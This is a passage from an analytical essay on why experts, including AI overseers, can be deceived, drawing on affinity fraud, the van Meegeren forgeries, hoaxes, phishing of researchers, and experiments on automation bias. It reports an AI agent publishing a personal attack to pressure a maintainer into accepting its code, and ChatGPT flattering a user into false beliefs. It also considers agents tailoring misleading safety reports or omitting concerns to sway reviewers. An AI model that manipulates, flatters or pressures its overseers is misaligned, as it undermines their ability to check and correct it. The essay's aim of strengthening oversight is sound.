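Close groups may also be unusually good at spreading warnings. Deason and colleagues cite the argument that news travels faster among people who are in frequent contact, and evidence from the aftermath of the Madoff fraud supports it. Gurun and colleagues used court records to find the names and addresses of 10,276 of Madoff's clients. They then compared investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with other advisers, before and after the fraud came to light.

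Advisers lost an additional 4.9 per cent of the assets they managed where the number of Madoff's victims per head was one standard deviation higher. Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew about $363 billion because of the loss of trust, and that the victims' own losses explain less than 5 per cent of this. The withdrawals were largest in areas with large Jewish populations, so distrust seems to have spread through the networks Madoff had used. There was no sign four years later that the money had come back.

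This warning came late, after Madoff had confessed, and it was imprecise, because investors withdrew money from advisers who had done nothing wrong. Advisers who resembled Madoff's firm lost the most, while those who offered financial planning, which involves more personal contact, lost less. If that contact reassured their clients, the clients were relying on the same kind of evidence that had misled Madoff's clients.

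Case records can't show how often close groups fall for fraud. If members warn each other early and nobody invests, the scheme never grows large enough to prosecute, and no researcher counts the group that resisted it. Leaving out these groups may make shared identity look more dangerous than it is. The records also miss frauds that nobody has discovered.

### From investors to oversight teams

None of these cases involved people who evaluate AI systems, so applying them to AI oversight is inference, but it has some basis. The SEC warns that affinity fraud can target any group that takes pride in its shared characteristics, including professional groups. In one of its cases, a former Marine defrauded veterans and serving members of the military. Members of an oversight team may have the same training, the same few past employers and many mutual friends. They may also be proud of their work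 and believe it is morally urgent.

Endorsement by a respected member is probably the closest parallel between affinity fraud and the manipulation of AI overseers. Suppose an AI agent's misleading safety report convinces a senior researcher, who recommends it. If four colleagues sign because she did, the file has five signatures but only one person has checked the report. Her colleagues can't detect the problem by judging her honesty, because she is honest. Even if all five had checked the report, a shared weakness might have made them all miss the same flaw.

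A good record could mislead a team the way regular payments misled investors. Users may truthfully say that an agent has done months of reliable work, but that work may have involved only routine tasks, not the kind that now needs approval. A shared mission could also delay correcting a mistake. A reviewer might feel disloyal questioning a colleague's approval, or might prefer to fix a bad decision quietly to protect the team's reputation.

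Overseers have some advantages over First Liberty's investors, whom nobody had appointed to check its loans. Checking is an overseer's job, and she can often open the logs herself. The AI agent also isn't a member of her team, though it can use the team's vocabulary and refer to the team's values. A team could test whether shared identity affects its own checking by giving some reviewers a safety argument under a trusted colleague's name and others the same argument under an outsider's name. If fewer reviewers open the evidence when they see the colleague's name, trust in her is replacing some of their checking.

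## Cases of experts deceived in their own field

Unlike First Liberty's investors, art historians who authenticate paintings, scientists who test claims and editors who decide whether to print papers have a duty to check what is put in front of them. Some of them have failed badly in public. Like the records of affinity fraud, these cases mostly leave out the people who resisted, but they show in detail what the deception appealed to, which check nobody made and how the truth came out.

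### Bredius and the forged Vermeer

In 1937 a lawyer asked the art historian Abraham Bredius, then 82, to look at a painting of Christ and his disciples at Emmaus. Han van Meegeren, a minor Dutch painter, had recently made it, but the lawyer said that he represented a Dutch family's estate. Bredius was a leading authority on Johannes Vermeer, who left only about 36 known paintings, and the art world had nicknamed Bredius "the Pope", according to Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter. Maliszewski writes in *Old Master, New Mimic* that Bredius declared the picture a Vermeer two days after examining it.

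Bredius announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*. He called the picture "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer", and wrote that he didn't need the signature or the brushwork on the bread to be convinced.

Scholars had long suspected that Vermeer had visited Italy, and Bredius believed that Italian painting had influenced him. Van Meegeren based his picture on a composition by the Italian painter Caravaggio. Its religious subject also made the forgery harder to compare with genuine works, because museums owned many of Vermeer's domestic interiors but hardly any of his early religious scenes.

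When a new find fits a scholar's theory, that is normally evidence that the find is genuine, but not if a forger knows the theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of undiscovered Vermeers would look Italian, compared with 3 per cent of forgeries by people who don't know Bredius's theory. An Italian look then multiplies the odds that a painting is genuine by ten (0.30 / 0.03). If the forgers know the theory and 90 per cent of their work looks Italian, the same look cuts the odds to a third of what they were (0.30 / 0.90). In that case, a close fit with Bredius's known views was a reason for suspicion. An AI overseer is in a similar position if an agent that can read her papers reports exactly the results she has predicted.

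The most obvious missing check was on the painting's whereabouts for nearly three centuries, since the family in the lawyer's story didn't exist. Laboratory tests might not have helped at first. Van Meegeren hardened his paint with Bakelite, a synthetic resin that scientists of the time could hardly detect, as the historian Jonathan Lopez told Essential Vermeer (2009). Analysts found nineteenth-century pigments in the Emmaus picture only much later, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*.

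Van Meegeren's later forgeries were easier to expose. He had used natural ultramarine in the Emmaus picture, as Vermeer would have done, but The Art Newspaper reports that he used a modern cobalt blue in a forgery that reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. By then buyers had learned from the first forgery to expect religious Vermeers. He sold a head of Christ and then "found" the large Last Supper for which it was supposedly a study.

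Other people's approval added little independent evidence. Dirk Hannema, the museum director who bought the Emmaus picture for 520,000 guilders, was Bredius's former pupil and was competing with the Rijksmuseum for it. When the picture first went on show, Time's *Art from a Linen Closet* noted that its wine jug and some of its models also appeared in well-known later Vermeers. A forger who had studied those paintings would naturally have borrowed from them.

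Lopez doubts that van Meegeren's biblical forgeries succeeded only because they fit scholarly theory. He argues that they also resembled the art of the 1930s and 1940s, especially art influenced by Nazism, so they appealed to people who had no theory about Vermeer. That would explain the crowds and the newspaper praise. But according to ArtBabble's *Van Meegerens Fake Vermeers*, van Meegeren had sent an intermediary to Bredius first, and he could offer the picture to dealers because Bredius had certified it.

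In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to Göring, a form of collaboration that could carry the death penalty. No expert had exposed him as a forger. He confessed to forgery to save himself, then painted another "Vermeer" under guard to prove it.

### Project Alpha and the Sokal hoax

The magician James Randi deceived a laboratory to test its controls, whereas van Meegeren had wanted money. In the late 1970s the physicist Peter Phillips began testing people for paranormal powers at a new laboratory at Washington University in St Louis. Randi wrote to him with advice on preventing trickery. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, volunteered as subjects without revealing that they were working with Randi. In what Randi called Project Alpha, they used ordinary conjuring tricks and far outperformed everyone else the laboratory tested.

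Shaw and Edwards offered the researchers what they hoped to find. A magician watching the sessions could probably have spotted the tricks. By Randi's account, the two had agreed to admit they were faking if anyone asked them directly, and nobody did. When rumours of a link to Randi reached Phillips, he tightened the procedures and the pair's results declined sharply. Randi announced the hoax at a press conference in 1983.

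Phillips still hadn't learned to see through conjuring, but he had changed the conditions so that he no longer needed to. The case is also weaker evidence about expertise than it looks, because he was an expert in physics and detecting the deception required expertise in magic tricks.

The same doubt applies to the hoax by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. In 1994 he submitted an article to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, claiming that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct and supporting this with nonsense about quantum gravity. He wanted to know whether the journal would print nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' ideological views. The journal published the article in a 1996 special issue on disputes about science, and Sokal then revealed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca*. The journal did not use outside peer review, and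 no physicist had checked the physics.

Two of the editors, Bruce Robbins and Andrew Ross, replied that they had thought the article "a little hokey" from the start. They said they had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and many of the footnotes, that he had refused, and that they had printed it because a physicist's interest in their field seemed worth recording. They also accused him of abusing their trust. They had an obvious motive to say that they had never been convinced. If they were telling the truth, though, Sokal got the article published without convincing them, because his profession and apparent sympathies outweighed their doubts.

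Sokal's article alone can't show that flattery got it accepted, because he didn't submit an equally bad one that attacked the editors' views. Later hoaxes suggest that missing checks matter at least as much. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent open-access journals a scientific paper with grave errors and no ideological appeal, and 157 of 304 accepted it, or 52 per cent. In 2017 and 2018 Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 hoax papers for journals in fields such as gender studies. By the time they stopped, journals had accepted seven and rejected six, an acceptance rate of 54 per cent among papers with a decision. The journals were too different for these rates to measure the effect of flattery, but Bohannon's results show that journals can accept bad papers without it.

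### False colleagues in security and policy research

Security researchers know a great deal about deception, but hackers have still deceived some of them. In January 2021 Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, described a campaign it attributed to North Korea. According to *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021), the hackers posed as fellow researchers, with a research blog and several social media profiles. Some genuine researchers unwittingly contributed guest posts to the blog. After making contact with their targets, the hackers proposed working together on software flaws and sent files that contained malware.

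The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) warned that the attackers wanted information such as undisclosed software flaws, so they approached the victims because of their expertise. That expertise also made the approach seem normal, since security researchers often discuss work with people they know only online and examine strangers' code as part of the job. The victims did not confirm who their new colleague was, and the guest posts by real researchers may have made that seem unnecessary. One victim owned a security research firm, according to The Stack's *Security researchers targeted*.

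Some researchers' computers were infected after they merely visited the blog, even though their software was fully up to date, so poor judgement wasn't the only cause. Weidemann advised researchers to use separate machines for browsing, for contact with others in the field and for their own research. This limits the damage from trusting the wrong person, however careful or gullible the researcher is. Dark Reading's *Google Updates on Campaign Targeting Security Researchers* (2021) reports that public exposure didn't stop the hackers, who had set up a new website by the end of March.

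In 2022 hackers linked to North Korea posed as editors or fellow analysts and asked foreign policy specialists for their opinions, sometimes by commissioning an article. Microsoft's security researchers said that several experts had sent information in reply. Daniel DePetris, an American analyst, received a request that seemed to come from the director of 38 North, a research programme on North Korea. He told Reuters that he discovered the deception when he contacted her with follow-up questions and learned that she hadn't sent the request.

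Experts in public policy get such requests all the time, and being asked for an opinion is mildly flattering. DePetris couldn't have worked out who had written the email from his knowledge of North Korea. He found out by asking the supposed sender, which a novice could also have done.

### Lemoine, LaMDA and the discovery delusions

In the cases so far, a person chose the target and planned the deception. No one was trying to mislead Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, but he still became more certain than he should have been. He was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language and hate speech when he became convinced that it was sentient. He made the claim public in June 2022. Google said the evidence didn't support it, and dismissed him the following month.

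Lemoine was also an ordained priest. He told the *Washington Post* that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. Some of his questions assumed the answer. In the conversation he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

The missing check was for someone with different expectations to question LaMDA. When the *Post*'s reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear. But if LaMDA fitted its answers to the questioner, its answers to Lemoine were no better evidence. One would expect this pattern from sycophancy, whereas a manipulative system with a fixed aim would have tried to convince the reporter too.

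In 2025 journalists described chatbots that had persuaded users they had made scientific discoveries. The *New York Times* examined in detail the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. He talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks and came to believe he had invented a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked more than 50 times for a reality check, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the discovery after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

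Brooks had no training in mathematics, so his case provides little direct evidence about experts. He checked repeatedly, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which had misled him. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the conversation for the newspaper, noticed that ChatGPT was mixing up the technical and everyday meanings of terms, a flaw that a specialist could see in the text. Press reports can't show how often working scientists go wrong in the same way in their own subjects, where the errors would presumably be subtler.

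### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer who helps decide which changes go into matplotlib, a graph-drawing software library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the changes to take responsibility for any new code. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

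The agent had searched his past contributions and found that he worked on performance improvements himself, so it called him a hypocrite. It called the rejection discrimination, attributed it to insecurity and a fear that AI would make him worthless, and said he was "better than this". If he had accepted that account, he would have had to reverse the decision to keep seeing himself as a fair judge of code.

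Shambaugh did not reverse the decision. The rule was older than the dispute and applied whatever his motives were, so an argument about his character gave him no reason to make an exception. He thinks he was unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an AI agent and understood how such agents worked, he had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to publish a reply. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code on its merits too.

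The agent had more success with onlookers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took its side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post without reading the original discussion. This is only Shambaugh's informal count, but it suggests a risk for overseers whose decisions depend on public or professional support.

The agent may not have acted alone. Its anonymous operator later denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted alone, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The programmer Willison (2026) thought that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection with its post.

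The technology site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site's senior AI reporter took responsibility. Shambaugh spotted the error, and Ars Technica withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Comparing the quotations with Shambaugh's blog would have revealed that they were false. Nobody had manipulated the reporter, so the case is a warning against assuming that manipulation explains every expert's mistake.

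### Experts who saw through it

In most of these cases the deception suited something the expert already believed, hoped for or did every day, and nobody made a fairly simple check that didn't rely on the expert's impression. Some experts with the same training but less at stake did better, as we would expect if the belief or hope caused the errors. Willy Auping, a curator at another Dutch museum, saw the forged Vermeer for which the Rijksmuseum had paid 1.3 million guilders. In his diary, which CODART quotes, he called the picture bad and crude and the attribution to Vermeer absurd.

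A 1951 letter in The Spectator provides weaker evidence. Its writer recalled visiting the banker Fritz Mannheimer's collection in 1932 and pointing out that the paint on a certified "Vermeer" wasn't yet dry. The painting was probably the one of a couple at a spinet (a small keyboard instrument) that Essential Vermeer lists among van Meegeren's forgeries. But the writer told the story nineteen years later, when the forgeries were widely known.

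Bredius published an article that same year calling the spinet picture one of Vermeer's finest. In it he also correctly dismissed another supposed Vermeer, a landscape, as a fake. He could recognise a forgery, so simple ignorance doesn't explain his mistakes.

In the security campaign, the hackers posted a video in which they appeared to exploit a flaw in Windows Defender, an antivirus program. According to Weidemann, several YouTube commenters recognised that it was fake, and the hackers used a second account to insist that it was real. The commenters had a technical claim to check, but a friendly message proposing joint research contained none, and some researchers accepted the proposal.

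This fits the idea that expertise protects people from false statements in their field but not from a false account of who is speaking or why. The email to DePetris and Tao's reading of the ChatGPT conversation fit it too. Bredius's case doesn't, because judging brushwork was his skill and he failed at it. His wish for a great discovery or the attraction of his own theory explains his mistake better.

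Noticing a problem also didn't help unless someone acted on it. Auping wrote his doubts in a diary, and the editors of *Social Text* printed an article they said they had found dubious. Shambaugh, by contrast, had the authority to refuse and a rule he could cite.

It is also unclear whether the doubters were better judges overall. A curator who dismissed every newly found Vermeer would have rejected all of van Meegeren's forgeries, but also the genuine Vermeer that Bredius had identified decades earlier, when it was attributed to another artist. Telling good judgement from general suspicion requires showing the same experts both sound and unsound work, and counting how often they wrongly accept or reject it.

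## Experiments on expert judgement and wrong machine advice

Medical researchers have shown doctors similar cases with right and wrong AI suggestions and counted how often the doctors went wrong. Experienced doctors usually resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do. Psychologists had earlier studied whether experts notice when something irrelevant has influenced them. Experience doesn't seem to help people notice such influence, and some experts deny influences that researchers can measure.

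### Anchors that experts denied

Anchoring is the tendency to make an estimate that is too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment published in 1987, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to tour a house and value it. They varied only the listing price. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listing price influenced them as much as it influenced the students, Requarth reports. Agents who saw the highest price, $149,900, valued the house at an average of $128,754, according to the property website EdgeProp.

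Using the listing price wasn't necessarily foolish, because a real listing price carries some information about what a house is worth. It is more troubling that most of the agents denied its influence, which the students admitted, and insisted that they had relied on the house's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. The agents may not have known that the price influenced them, or they may have known and given the answer that sounded professional. In either case, an overseer who did the same would leave the real reason for her verdict out of her justification, and a colleague reading it couldn't correct for the influence.

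Researchers often measure anchoring with an index:

**anchoring index = (average estimate after high anchor − average estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)**

An index of zero means people ignored the anchor, and 100 per cent means their estimates moved as far as the anchor did. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study of agents and students, found an index of 67 per cent for the agents. At that index, raising the listing price by $30,000 would raise their valuations by about $20,000.

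Judges show the same tendency. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student with no legal expertise played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. The index is about 36 per cent (an 8-month difference in sentences divided by a 22-month difference in demands).

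*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) tested anchors that carried no information about the right sentence. Experienced legal professionals gave sentences closer to the one demanded even when the researchers told them the demand was random. Their sentences were also closer to a number they had produced themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had secretly loaded.

An anchor can also pull estimates down. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes a study in which judges decided how much to award a seriously injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that the damages fell short of a $75,000 minimum. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29 per cent less than the $1,249,000 average among the other judges.

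Numbers that seem relevant affect judgements more than random ones do, according to a meta-analysis of 45 legal experiments that *The debiasing paradox* cites. An AI agent's estimate of how often a model fails would seem relevant to almost all reviewers. They would be right to give it some weight, which makes it hard for them to tell when they have given it too much.

Asking experts about their habits won't reveal how much they miss. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* introduces a questionnaire on how often judges use mental shortcuts, including anchoring, but judges can't report an anchor they haven't noticed.

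### Feeling like an expert

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich reported two studies of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. People with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other people's, and if anything slightly larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. An overseer who readily admits that she is biased may therefore be just as biased as a colleague who denies it. However, both studies looked at general ability in students, which is different from expertise in a field.

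People also tend to think that deceptive persuasion works mainly on others, which psychologists call the illusion of invulnerability. Sagarin and colleagues studied it in 2002 using advertisements that relied on fake authority. Teaching people to recognise such advertisements helped them resist the advertisements, especially when the researchers first showed them that one had just fooled them. The participants were again students. Experts may find it even easier to believe that they are exceptions, but the experiments didn't test that.

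Feeling like an expert might also make people more closed-minded. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) argue in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that this happens because social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic. They call this "earned dogmatism" and report six experiments that support it. In one, 50 online participants took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge, according to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*.

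An easy test can make people feel knowledgeable without teaching them anything, so the experiment could separate the feeling of expertise from actual knowledge. But its participants did not have to be experts. Each group had just 25 people, so researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Direct replications published in 2018 produced the effect with only some of the methods of making people feel expert. Earned dogmatism is therefore a plausible but unestablished risk for senior reviewers.

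Knowing about AI may not improve self-assessment either. Requarth describes a 2025 study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. Requarth concludes that knowledge of AI made their self-assessment worse, but the study found only an association. If it measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, some participants who scored as literate may have been overconfident about both AI and the test. It was also hard to separate actual from perceived knowledge in the fraud surveys.

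Requarth's argument about scientists began with a neuroscientist who told him that she wasn't worried about AI influencing her thinking, because her mind was active and she didn't feel beholden to its comments. He admits that he also judges himself by whether he feels influenced, rather than by looking for evidence that he has been. He shows that this feeling is a poor test by citing an experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, but most of them described these as reasonable and balanced. He also cites a 1997 experiment on flattery by computers.

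His evidence comes from estate agents, lawyers, radiologists and members of the public, and he expects only that scientists are not completely resistant to AI's influence. That is almost certainly true, but it leaves open whether AI shifts a scientist's thinking slightly or a great deal. His argument better supports distrusting the feeling of being uninfluenced, because people in several very different groups felt that way and were wrong.

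### Wrong AI suggestions and years of experience

The medical experiments are more direct, because they measure how often doctors accept wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had made the system up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

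A smaller experiment used a commercial AI product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

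In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 fictional breast cases. The trainees read reports instead of looking at images. Each report included an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was either about right or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

| | What the researchers measured | Least experienced | Most experienced |
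|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grades, with right and then wrong suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarms that readers rated as certainly harmless, without and then with the AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct decisions about what to do next, with right and then wrong estimates | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

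Wrong advice did less harm to the most experienced readers in all three experiments. Dratsch and colleagues found that when the supposed AI suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists had a bias of 4.0 towards the suggestion, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage trainees chose the right next step 48 per cent of the time for cancers that the AI estimate made look harmless, compared with 92 per cent when the estimate was right.

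The experiments differ widely on how much experience protects people from wrong advice. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But that experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, and Diagnostic Imaging notes that it included no readings without AI. If these radiologists would have graded 70 per cent of the images correctly on their own (a figure invented for illustration), right advice would have added about 12 percentage points to their accuracy and wrong advice would have removed about 25. The 37-point gap between the two would then overstate the harm done by wrong advice.

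The task probably matters as well. Neighbouring BI-RADS grades can look alike, so even a good radiologist may accept a suggestion that is one grade off. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues grouped the grades into three bands and used wrong estimates that were far from the correct answer. This made the errors easier for an expert to spot, and a small shift in her judgement would not have counted as a mistake.

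The perfect result for the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study comes from only three people, who made 30 ratings of false alarms between them, so a fourth reader could have changed it noticeably. In the breast study, the most experienced participants were still trainees. They had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so their resistance may have come from that training more than from their seniority.

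They could also tell good advice from bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when its estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. The early-stage trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. This is good evidence that training helps people recognise plain errors in their field. It doesn't show that trained people would notice an influence on their own thinking, because the participants rated the AI's estimate and not its effect on them.

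The AI also affected experienced readers in ways that did not show in their diagnoses. Kim and colleagues found that very experienced readers spent 23 per cent less time on a scan with the AI's help. They may have been working more efficiently, or checking less. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up on anything the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A false alarm can therefore change what an expert does even if she doesn't believe it. An AI overseer who orders another week of tests to protect herself would be in the same position.

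Not every study finds that experts resist wrong advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Its feedback did not help either group when it was wrong. Both groups also reported less trust in it by the end, so they had noticed that something was wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that findings conflict on whether experts show automation bias. They suspect that many contradictions in this research arise because the tasks differ in ways that researchers don't describe.

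### Yielding part of the way

A suggestion can change an expert's decision even if the expert doesn't fully accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The participants did this for 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, for the same images with an AI prediction on the screen.

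A standard way to measure such influence is the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

A pathologist who first estimates that a sample has 20 per cent tumour cells, sees an AI prediction of 40 per cent and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If a genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, moving only halfway towards the AI's estimate is enough to change her answer from "don't test" to "test". A reviewer deciding whether a model's failure rate is above or below a limit could change her verdict in the same way.

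Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 in the pathologists' final estimates, compared with 0.55 for their own first estimates. When the pathologists had only ten seconds for each image, the weights were almost equal (0.48 and 0.50).

The AI made estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a pathologist whose first estimate was on the right side of the 25 per cent threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, a pathologist followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one.

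The researchers report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right. If the pathologists had been right and the AI wrong in 100 of them (an invented figure), the pathologists would have given in to the AI in 38 per cent of those cases.

But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, and people often give a different answer the second time. No group of pathologists repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how many would have crossed the threshold anyway.

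Experience reduced reliance on the AI here too. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, pathologists with under five years' experience averaged 0.51, and those with over 15 years scored about 0.18 lower, though they still relied on the AI considerably.

The results for confidence complicate the idea that overconfident experts are easy to mislead. Pathologists who felt sure of their first, unaided estimate relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt sure of their estimate while using the AI relied on it more. The AI may have reassured this second group into accepting its prediction, or they may have felt sure because they had ended up agreeing with it. An overseer's confidence recorded before she reads an agent's report would therefore mean something different from her confidence afterwards.

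### What the AI fails to flag

Most of these experiments involved wrong suggestions. An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out, and experience may offer less protection against omissions. Requarth describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which 50 professional mammography readers examined cases with and without a computer program that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the program.

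This is the clearest sign in the medical research that help from a machine can harm the best experts most. A skilled reader finds cancers that the program misses, but she may overlook some of them if an area looks safer to her because the program left it unmarked. A weaker reader might have missed the same cancers anyway.

But six readers is a very small sample, and selecting the best performers can create a false decline. Some people come top of a group partly through luck, and they tend to do worse the next time whatever tool they use. If Povyakalo and colleagues chose the top six using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, luck could explain part of the drop.

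*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a more recent eye-tracking study with broadly similar results. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. This study was also small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

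Overseers of AI rely heavily on summaries, so they face this problem often. An agent that reviews ten thousand lines of logs and reports three concerns also implies that the rest is fine. An expert can test the three concerns, but nothing prompts her to check what the agent left out.

### Visible reasoning, training and loss of skill

Developers often hope that people will catch an AI's mistakes if they can see how it reached its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians assess answers to 315 medical cases. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 model with guideline search and other tools, the same model without tools, and an older model. The physicians trusted the reasoning of the version with tools in 84 per cent of cases. In 45 per cent of those cases, they did so mainly because it cited literature or guidelines.

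The physicians ranked 24 per cent of that version's wrong answers first, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first, even if all were bad. Ranking at random would have put about a third of the wrong answers first. The physicians also put about 95 per cent of the version's correct answers first, so they were fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study didn't compare physicians by experience, and none of them was treating a patient.

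Citations can make people trust an answer just because it looks well researched. But the physicians evidently checked some of the content, because in 30 per cent of the cases where they rejected the reasoning, the model had misapplied the evidence it found.

Training people in how AI works may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without added errors. The course did not prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

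Sánchez also cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The weakness may therefore lie in how people take advice in general, and a reviewer who is wary of AI could still accept the same mistake from a colleague.

An expert who resists everything an AI suggests is hard to manipulate but also loses the benefit of its correct advice. In a trial with more than 100,000 women in Sweden, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 without it. In another trial, 50 physicians reasoned through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions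 that contradicted their first impressions.

Any protection that expertise provides may also fade. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced specialists in Poland who performed colonoscopies with and without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they performed without it in the three months afterwards. Nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. But if the specialists did lose some skill, an overseer who lets an agent do most of her checking could lose some of hers.

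### Errors that nobody fitted to the reader

None of these experiments tailored the advice to the person who received it. In the clinical studies, the wrong suggestion depended on the case, and the AI had no information about the reader's theories, habits or reputation. The judges' dice rolls depended on neither the case nor the judge. The results therefore measure resistance to plain error, and resistance to manipulation could be weaker.

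A message fitted to an expert's beliefs would remove one cue that helped the advanced trainees, who lost confidence in the AI when its estimate clashed with their own reading of the case. If a system could predict that reading, it could choose errors that didn't clash with it, mostly by agreeing with mistakes the trainee was already inclined to make. Expertise would still give some protection because experienced people make fewer such mistakes, but they would have less reason to recheck the ones they did make.

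## Experiments on flattery and agreement

Flattery depends on how the recipient sees herself, and agreement depends on what she already thinks. Research on either is therefore closer to a study of tailored messages than the medical experiments were, since their wrong suggestions did not vary with the recipient. This research suggests that agreement can mislead even people who reason well, though in one large experiment agreeable AI advice made people's choices more moderate.

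### Flattery from people and simple computers

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. People in the flattery group knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than people who received neutral feedback did. They reacted much like people who believed the praise was sincere. But each group had only about 14 people, and the experiment measured how they felt without asking them to decide whether to accept a claim from the computer.

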